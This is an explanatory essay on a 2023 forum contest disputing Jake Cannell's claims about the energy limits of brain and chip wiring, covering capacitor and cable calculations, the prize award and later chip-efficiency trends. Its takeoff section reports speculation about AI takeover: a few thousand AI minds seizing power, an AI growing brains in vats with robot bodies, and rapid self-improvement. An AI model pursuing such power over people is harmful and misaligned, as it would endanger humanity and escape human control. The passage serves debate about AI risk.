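Energy does disappear in chip wires, for a more ordinary reason. A wire and the metal around it form an unintended capacitor, a pair of conductors that stores charge. Changing the wire's voltage charges or discharges this capacitor and turns the energy into heat. Byrnes estimated the loss per bit at ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. He took the capacitance per metre to be ten times ε₀, a physical constant equal to 8.85 × 10^-12 farads per metre, and the voltage to be 0.5 volts:

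½ × (10 × 8.85 × 10^-12) × 0.5² = 1.1 × 10^-11 joules per metre, or 11 fJ per bit per millimetre

A reader pointed him to measurements of an Intel chip process with a somewhat higher capacitance, 0.15 femtofarads per micrometre. That gives 19 fJ at 0.5 volts and 75 fJ at 1 volt. Byrnes's model thus gives much the same range as Cannell's estimates of 10 to 100 fJ, so it is impossible to tell from the energy use of present chips which model is right.

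Byrnes called the agreement a remarkable coincidence, though less remarkable than it looks, since both estimates combine similar physical quantities. The voltages are similar because thermal energy sets both. A transistor needs an energy barrier about 20 kT high to block nearly all electrons, which is about half a volt for a single electron. The amounts of charge are also similar. At half a volt, a wire with Byrnes's capacitance carries about 0.3 of an electron's charge per nanometre, while Cannell's tile has one electron.

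The models give different energies at lower voltages. In the tile model, a wire at 10 millivolts needs a hundred times as many electrons to represent a reliable bit as one at 1 volt, so the energy stays the same. In the capacitor model, the charge falls along with the voltage, so cutting the voltage to a tenth cuts the energy to a hundredth. Byrnes gave the example of a wire signalling at plus or minus 10 millivolts inside a grounded metal tube ten times as wide, with a vacuum between them. It would use 0.0012 fJ per bit per millimetre, even if the wire were only a nanometre thick, as long as it still conducted normally.

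Cannell asked why, if this was possible, an entire industry devoted to saving energy had failed to do it. Byrnes answered that the wire has to operate transistors. The random voltage in a wire, called Johnson noise, is so small that about 0.7 millivolts would be enough for a clear signal. The transistor at the end requires about 500 millivolts, and chip designers use the same voltage for both. The wire's voltage is therefore about 700 times higher than the signal requires, and its losses are about 500,000 times higher, which Byrnes rounded to six orders of magnitude.

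That factor is too generous for short wires. Byrnes wrote in a footnote that every bit might need up to about 20 kT regardless of distance, but ignored this because it is so small. A wire 100 micrometres long loses only about 1.1 fJ per bit today, and dividing this by 500,000 gives about half of kT. With a fixed minimum of 20 kT, the possible saving for that wire is about 13,000-fold, which is still far more than Cannell's model permits.

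To achieve any of this, engineers would have to put a tiny voltage converter in front of every transistor or replace the transistor with a switch that works at around a millivolt. Byrnes listed several candidates. One is a mechanical contact that carries the charge of hundreds of electrons, so that a small voltage can move it despite thermal noise. Another links two blocks of piezoelectric material, so that a low voltage deforms one block, which presses on the other and produces a higher voltage. Most of these ideas came to him from Eli Yablonovitch, a Berkeley professor whose research centre received $50 million from the US National Science Foundation over ten years. Byrnes believed that at least some of them rest on sound physics, but he did not expect them in commercial chips soon. Cannell predicted that they would fail or turn out to depend on reversible computing.

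### A hundred metres of coaxial cable

Ege Erdil thought both sides' arguments were incomplete. He agreed that the tile model was unphysical and strange, but suspected that something would go wrong if an engineer tried to beat Cannell's figure for wire energy by a large factor. He raised the example of a long Ethernet cable carrying 40 gigabits a second, but doubted that it would beat the figure by that much. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel credited him as the first to suggest calculating the heat loss of an actual cable.

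DaemonicSigil had already calculated that a signal has to arrive with only about kT ln 2 of energy per bit to stand out from Johnson noise, however long the line is. But that calculation ignored resistance, which was the point in dispute. The nanoelectronics physicist spxtr addressed resistance using the example of a commercial coaxial cable, the LDF5-50A, in which a metal tube surrounds a central conductor. According to spxtr, this cable loses 10.9 decibels per 100 metres at 5 gigahertz. O'Reilly's *There are myriad antenna feed cables available* lists a loss of 2.3 decibels per 100 feet at half that frequency. Resistive loss rises roughly with the square root of frequency, so the loss at 5 gigahertz would be about 10.7 decibels per 100 metres, close to spxtr's figure.

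The calculation has four steps:

- **Heat:** of 1 watt sent into 100 metres of cable, 94 milliwatts come out, so the cable turns 906 milliwatts into heat. (A loss of 10.9 decibels would actually leave 81 milliwatts, which barely changes the result.)
- **Noise:** at the cable's maximum temperature of about 370 kelvin, Johnson noise over a bandwidth of 5 gigahertz is kT × 5 × 10^9 = 2.5 × 10^-11 watts.
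- **Capacity:** the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data without errors, as bandwidth × log2(1 + signal/noise). Here that is 5 × 10^9 × log2(1 + 0.094 / (2.5 × 10^-11)), or about 160 gigabits a second.
- **Heat per bit:** 0.906 watts divided by 1.6 × 10^11 bits a second and by 100,000 millimetres is just under 6 × 10^-17 joules.

Spxtr estimated that sending a bit along a cable takes about 0.05 fJ per millimetre, about 200 times less than Cannell's figure of 10 fJ. This estimate does not depend much on the assumptions. A hundred times more noise raises it only to 0.07 fJ, and increasing the cable's loss to 50 decibels does not quite double it.

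The weak point is the receiver, which would have to distinguish about 60,000 voltage levels ten billion times a second to get 160 gigabits a second out of this bandwidth. That would be very hard for any electronics. A weaker signal makes this easier and also uses less energy per bit. With an input of a millionth of a watt, the same formulas give about 59 gigabits a second with only 60 or so levels, and the heat falls to 1.5 × 10^-7 fJ per bit per millimetre. Erdil calculated that as the input power approaches zero, the heat approaches 3.3 × 10^-10 fJ per bit per millimetre, although the data rate also approaches zero. For the whole 100 metres, that is between 6 and 7 kT per bit. Erdil found spxtr's calculation fairly convincing, pending an answer from Cannell.

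It was still a calculation, and Cannell had asked for a measurement. He had promised to change his mind immediately if someone found an ordinary room-temperature wire device confidently measured at less than 2 fJ per bit per millimetre. Byrnes had proposed sending 40 gigabits a second through a 30-metre Ethernet cable coiled in an insulated box and seeing how warm the box gets. Cannell's limit implies at least 2.4 watts of heat, while Byrnes expected less than 0.05 watts. Nobody in the thread reported trying it.

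Cannell's main reply to spxtr was that real cable devices use about 1 to 5 fJ per bit per millimetre, far more than the calculation predicts. One of his examples was a 5-metre copper cable rated at under 1 watt for 40 gigabits a second, or at most 5 fJ per bit per millimetre. Spxtr pointed out that these ratings include the electronics at each end, and that "under 1 watt" for every length of cable gives only an upper bound. The cables are also cheaper and lossier than the one in the example, and their receivers need stronger signals. Another of Cannell's examples, a 15-metre cable rated at half a watt for 40 gigabits a second, comes to 0.8 fJ per bit per millimetre with the electronics included, which is already below the limit he had challenged others to beat. He was not sure the cable kept its full data rate at that length, and he wanted a measurement rather than a maker's rating, but the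 figure is hard to reconcile with a firm limit of 2 fJ per bit per millimetre.

Cannell also argued that published cable losses might describe a steady current, whereas a signal has to get electrons moving again for each bit. DaemonicSigil replied that the losses are measured on real signals at the frequency in question, so they include any such effect. Cannell's own estimate, based on the motion of the electrons, was about 0.01 fJ per bit per millimetre, even lower than spxtr's result. He then multiplied it by a guessed factor of 100 for other losses, which raised it to the level of the devices.

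### What "fundamental" meant

Cannell had a better defence in that his essay was about wiring at the scale of a chip, whereas the coaxial cable in spxtr's example is more than 2 centimetres thick. DaemonicSigil agreed that the example does not carry over directly to chips. A cable can carry short pulses that charge only the stretch they are passing through, but a signal at 1 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 30 centimetres, far longer than a chip's wires, so a chip has to charge a whole wire at once. The cable still shows that the minimum energy per nanometre Cannell proposed does not apply to resistive metal wires in general. For wires on a chip, the case against him rests on Byrnes's argument about voltage.

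Cannell responded to that argument in the comments under Byrnes's post in June 2023. He blamed part of the confusion on his "regrettable use of fundamental" in the essay. He had meant a trade-off between size, speed and energy for devices packed as densely as possible, in which single electrons represent bits. He retreated considerably from the claim that every nanometre of wire requires a fixed minimum energy, writing that using single electrons to send bits along wires is obviously inefficient and that larger signals can do much better if there is room for them. Even at the smallest scale, he thought carbon nanotubes might get down to about 0.1 fJ per bit per millimetre, though much more slowly than copper.

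Another commenter there went back to the papers by Cavin, Zhirnov and colleagues from which Cannell took the tiles. Those papers describe an extremely dense processor in which each switch must pass its output to about four others. An electron spread along the connecting wire could turn up at any of them, so the switch needs enough electrons to give every input a good chance of detecting one. The energy grows with the number of tiles because the output has to be copied to several switches. For long wires, the same researchers use the ordinary capacitor formula, as Byrnes did.

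Cannell still took it as evidence of a real physical frontier that evolution and engineering had arrived at similar wire energies with completely different materials. By his own figures, though, the thinnest axons use about 100 fJ per bit per millimetre and the insulated ones about 5, so the energies he called similar span a factor of twenty. Byrnes's account also suggests that, because axons and chip wires both have to operate gates that respond only to voltages well above thermal noise, the similarity may come from the gates at least as much as from the wires.

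## The award of July 2023 and what followed

Gietelink Oldenziel announced four winners on 24 July 2023: Steven Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil. All four had questioned Cannell's physics. Each received $150, and Gietelink Oldenziel, Eli Tyre and Cannell himself provided the $600.

In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel praised Byrnes for his patience, learning and open mind, and quoted a long passage from his post about wires. DaemonicSigil won for the calculations and simulations in the post on erasing bits. Spxtr won for four comments, the last being the coaxial-cable calculation. Erdil won for pressing Cannell and his critics to spell out where they disagreed. Gietelink Oldenziel again left readers to decide who was right. Wentworth's check of the cooling section, which had led Cannell to promise clarifications, did not win a share.

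Gietelink Oldenziel had once been sympathetic enough to Cannell's ideas to give a talk on them. By July he was much more sceptical, and wrote that he had not realised how far they differed from academic physics. He thought the tile model "seems likely invalid" and that Cannell needed at least to explain his claims in much more detail and submit them to peer review. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs in brains and computers sensible, and said they still influenced his thinking about future hardware and superintelligent machines. His change of mind is evidence that the critics were persuasive, but only weak evidence that they were right, because he could not check the physics himself.

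He hoped to hold another contest, on Yudkowsky's views about nanotechnology. One reader offered money for it, and another asked who would defend those views, since Yudkowsky probably did not want to debate them. It is unclear whether the contest ever took place.

### A heated thread

The contest drew more than a hundred detailed comments, and some of the exchanges became repetitive. Byrnes described how each man would explain why the other had to be wrong, Cannell using the tile model and Byrnes using the standard formulas for wires. Cannell was also frustrated, complaining that he had broken his argument into five numbered propositions and Byrnes would not tell him which ones he rejected.

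Two participants stopped arguing with Cannell. One, the commenter who had objected to comparing synapses with FLOP/s, found Cannell's tone tiresome and cited phrases such as "this is just nonsense". The other, spxtr, had threatened to assume bad faith if Cannell ignored the central argument again. Cannell answered that he felt no obligation to respond while spxtr refused to admit that the tile model had made roughly correct predictions. Spxtr called the model a "crackpot theory" and apologised for wasting everyone's time.

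Gietelink Oldenziel tried to keep people involved. In the comments under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he thanked spxtr, asked what would make it comfortable to continue, and pointed out that winning did not require convincing Cannell. He also told Cannell that spxtr was the second person to leave. Earlier he had asked DaemonicSigil how much time the mathematics would take, so that there would be a chance to enter. Spxtr agreed to discuss the physics with other people, and that discussion produced the coaxial-cable calculation. Erdil remarked that most of the quarrel would probably have been unnecessary if spxtr had posted the calculation at the start.

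One reader, who had a master's degree in biomedical engineering, collected the passages on cooling from the essay and the comments, which made the dispute easier to follow. Cannell replied that he had used "wire energy" in two senses: the total energy of a brain's wiring, which falls when the brain shrinks, and the energy per bit per nanometre, which does not. Gietelink Oldenziel said he would probably set aside some of the prize money for work like this, but the reader was not among the four winners.

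### What an efficient brain means for takeoff

Gietelink Oldenziel had kept AI takeoff out of the judging, but for many participants it was the main reason to care about the physics. Vaniver, another forum member, thought the brain probably did run close to the thermodynamic limit of efficiency, but that this did not matter for the danger from AI. Vaniver worried about a computer that could use 10 kilowatts or 10 megawatts to do more than a person, not one that could match a person on 10 watts. In an earlier comment on the original essay, Vaniver had compared brains to birds, which fly a long way on few calories. An aeroplane uses far more energy but can still outcompete a bird, because its fuel is cheap and its passengers care about speed.

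In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo argues that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work almost as well for human purposes. Cannell generally agreed, and told Kokotajlo that the brain efficiency argument was a reason to expect human-level AI soon. He reasoned that if physics prevents the brain from doing many more operations than a modern GPU, chips are already powerful enough and only the right design is missing. In his account, brain efficiency therefore suggests that human-level AI will arrive early and then improve more slowly.

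Byrnes doubted that the second part followed. He had pointed out that electricity is cheap compared with wages, and he also expected the world to run out of GPUs long before it ran out of power for them. Even if nothing could beat the brain's efficiency, he argued, an AI that mastered synthetic biology could grow brains in vats. They could be much larger than a human head allows, with better cooling and radio links to robot bodies. Cannell objected that such brains would take too long to train, and that the advantage of silicon is speed of thought. He also thought efficiency matters a lot for robots.

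They also disagreed about how many machine minds would be dangerous. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell had estimated that the GPUs Nvidia produced in 2021 could perform as many operations as about 5 million brains. Byrnes reduced this to 5,000 to allow for the GPUs' limited memory, and thought that even 5,000 would be enough for a takeover, since Hitler and Stalin had each taken power over a noticeable fraction of humanity with one brain. Cannell replied that Nvidia made only a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year, and that it took more than one to equal a brain. He saw chips as the immediate bottleneck and power as a further limit. If each AI used 20 kilowatts, the world's power output of just under 5 terawatts would support about 250 million of them.

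Those limits still leave room for great change. Cannell calculated that at 1 kilowatt per AI, the world's power could run a few billion AIs at human speed, or a few million that thought a thousand times faster. When a commenter asked whether the second case wouldn't be "insanely transformative", Cannell agreed. He had gone further in his essay, predicting that better software and brain-like chips would eventually cut each AI's power use to about 10 watts. The world could then support up to a trillion AIs, and its economy would grow at least a hundredfold. Another commenter objected to comparing the total computing power of AI with that of humanity, because people coordinate badly and the conquistadors had far less total brainpower than the peoples they conquered.

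The strongest objections concerned software. One commenter argued that Einstein's brain did not use noticeably more power than other people's, so large differences in ability are possible on nearly the same hardware. The commenter saw no reason why that hardware could not support a mind far more productive than Einstein's. An employee of Cannell's company, who agreed with him about energy, also thought an AI could rapidly improve itself through software. The employee added that signals travel along axons at 0.5 to 10 metres a second and along electrical wires at about 250 million metres a second. Cannell accepted that speed was the main advantage of digital minds. On software, he relied on his argument that evolution had tuned the brain's algorithms too, which is a reason to expect smaller gains. Neither he nor his critics had an estimate of how large the gains might be.

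Wentworth complained that Cannell's claims about superintelligence were true only with qualifications he had left out. For example, the essay stated that a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. Wentworth pointed out that this comparison rules out any difference in hardware speed by definition. Cannell explained that he had meant that the brain is so slow that it has to get a lot done in each step, so a digital mind that thinks very fast will also need a brain-like design.

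Wentworth then listed ways engineers could improve on evolution. Evolution has had little time to refine the features that separate humans from other apes, and it cannot redesign a whole system at once. Engineers also don't have to fit a brain through a birth canal, build everything out of cells or make each new mind learn from scratch. He argued that AI has a chance of greatly outperforming brains if even one of these limits is severe for brains and easy for engineers to overcome.

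Cannell disagreed most about the recent features. He thought that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain and that language sets people apart. He also doubted that a bigger brain would help much. Research on language models shows how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more training data, and he took it to mean that the human brain is already too large for the data of one lifetime. A commenter doubted that such results apply to people, since nobody knows how to convert neurons and years of experience into the quantities used for language models. Cannell did agree that human technology has an advantage over evolution, which supports the comparison with aeroplanes. His reason was that engineers can use rare materials and high-energy processes to build fast processors that use a lot of power.

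In the comments under the award post, one reader argued that if a superhuman AI needed at least 10 kilowatts, governments could hope to keep individuals from building one at home. Another replied that a single rack in a data centre uses about 10 kilowatts, and a powerful desktop computer already uses about 1 kilowatt.

In later forum comments, Cannell still connected an efficient brain with a slow takeoff. He added that without a sharp jump in abilities, people will have many chances to make AI safe, such as by testing it in simulations. He also became more specific about hardware, estimating that running one brain-sized network would take a hundred RTX 4090s, a graphics card for gamers. Each card can nominally perform at least as many operations a second as his estimate of 10^14 for the brain's synapses, but it can read only 10^12 bytes of memory a second, and the network would need about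 10^14.

### Chips since 2022

Five months after the award, Erdil and two colleagues at the research group Epoch published their own estimate of how efficient conventional chips can become. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, add up the energy that a 4-bit arithmetic operation uses in transistors and in wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

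Q is the heat released when one transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch, with one wire charged per transistor. C is a wire's capacitance per metre, L is its length and V is the voltage. The researchers chose a plausible range for each quantity and repeatedly drew random values from these ranges.

They largely agree with Cannell on transistors. Their range for Q runs from 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, and the geometric mean of its endpoints is about 1.1 eV, almost exactly his figure for a reliable bit. For wires they use the capacitor formula, as Byrnes did. Charging a millimetre of wire takes 0.2 fJ with their lowest capacitance and voltage, a fiftieth of Cannell's 10 fJ for error-corrected signals, and 72 fJ with their highest, which is within his range.

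Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. To compare this with Nvidia's H100 chip, they assumed that a 16-bit operation needs sixteen times as much energy as a 4-bit one, because the work of multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. That gives a limit of 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five either way, which puts the possible improvement between about 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

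Cannell had estimated that GPUs were one to two orders of magnitude from their limit, and probably closer to one. The two estimates differ slightly in scope, because his was for a chip that performs all the same logic with less energy, whereas Ho and colleagues also allow for simpler circuits. They estimate that an H100 has about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit multiplication as a bare multiplier would need. Like Cannell, they leave out reversible computing.

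Cannell also predicted that chipmakers would in practice achieve less than a tenfold gain in energy efficiency over the chips of 2021. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which includes data from 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40 percent a year. If that rate has held since 2021, chips are now about five times as efficient, and they would pass Cannell's tenfold limit around 2028. The comparison is rough, because some of the improvement may come from circuits better suited to AI rather than from more efficient transistors and wires.

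Cannell's forecast for the supply of chips is easier to check. He expected total computing output to grow by 200 percent a year and exceed that of all human brains in about a decade. Growth of 200 percent strictly means tripling, which would take annual output from the equivalent of 5 million brains to 8 billion in under seven years. A decade fits annual doubling better. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5 times a year, which is between those two rates. Cannell was about right on growth, although counting operations ignores the memory limits he later emphasised.

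The evidence on cost has so far favoured Byrnes. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100, which sold for about $30,000 in 2023, would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. They added that energy prices would eventually limit how cheap computing can get, however cheap the chips become, which is closer to Cannell's view.

In January 2026, The Decoder reported an Epoch AI estimate that the AI chips sold by then needed more than 10 gigawatts. At Cannell's 1 kilowatt each, that would run about 10 million brain-sized AIs on roughly 0.2 percent of the 5 terawatts he gave for the whole world. But computing power is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, and efficiency by only 1.4. If both rates continued, the electrical power needed would grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year and reach 5 terawatts in about eleven years. Chipmakers and power companies may well fail to keep up that pace, in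 which case the limits Cannell described on the number of AIs would take effect at a lower level.
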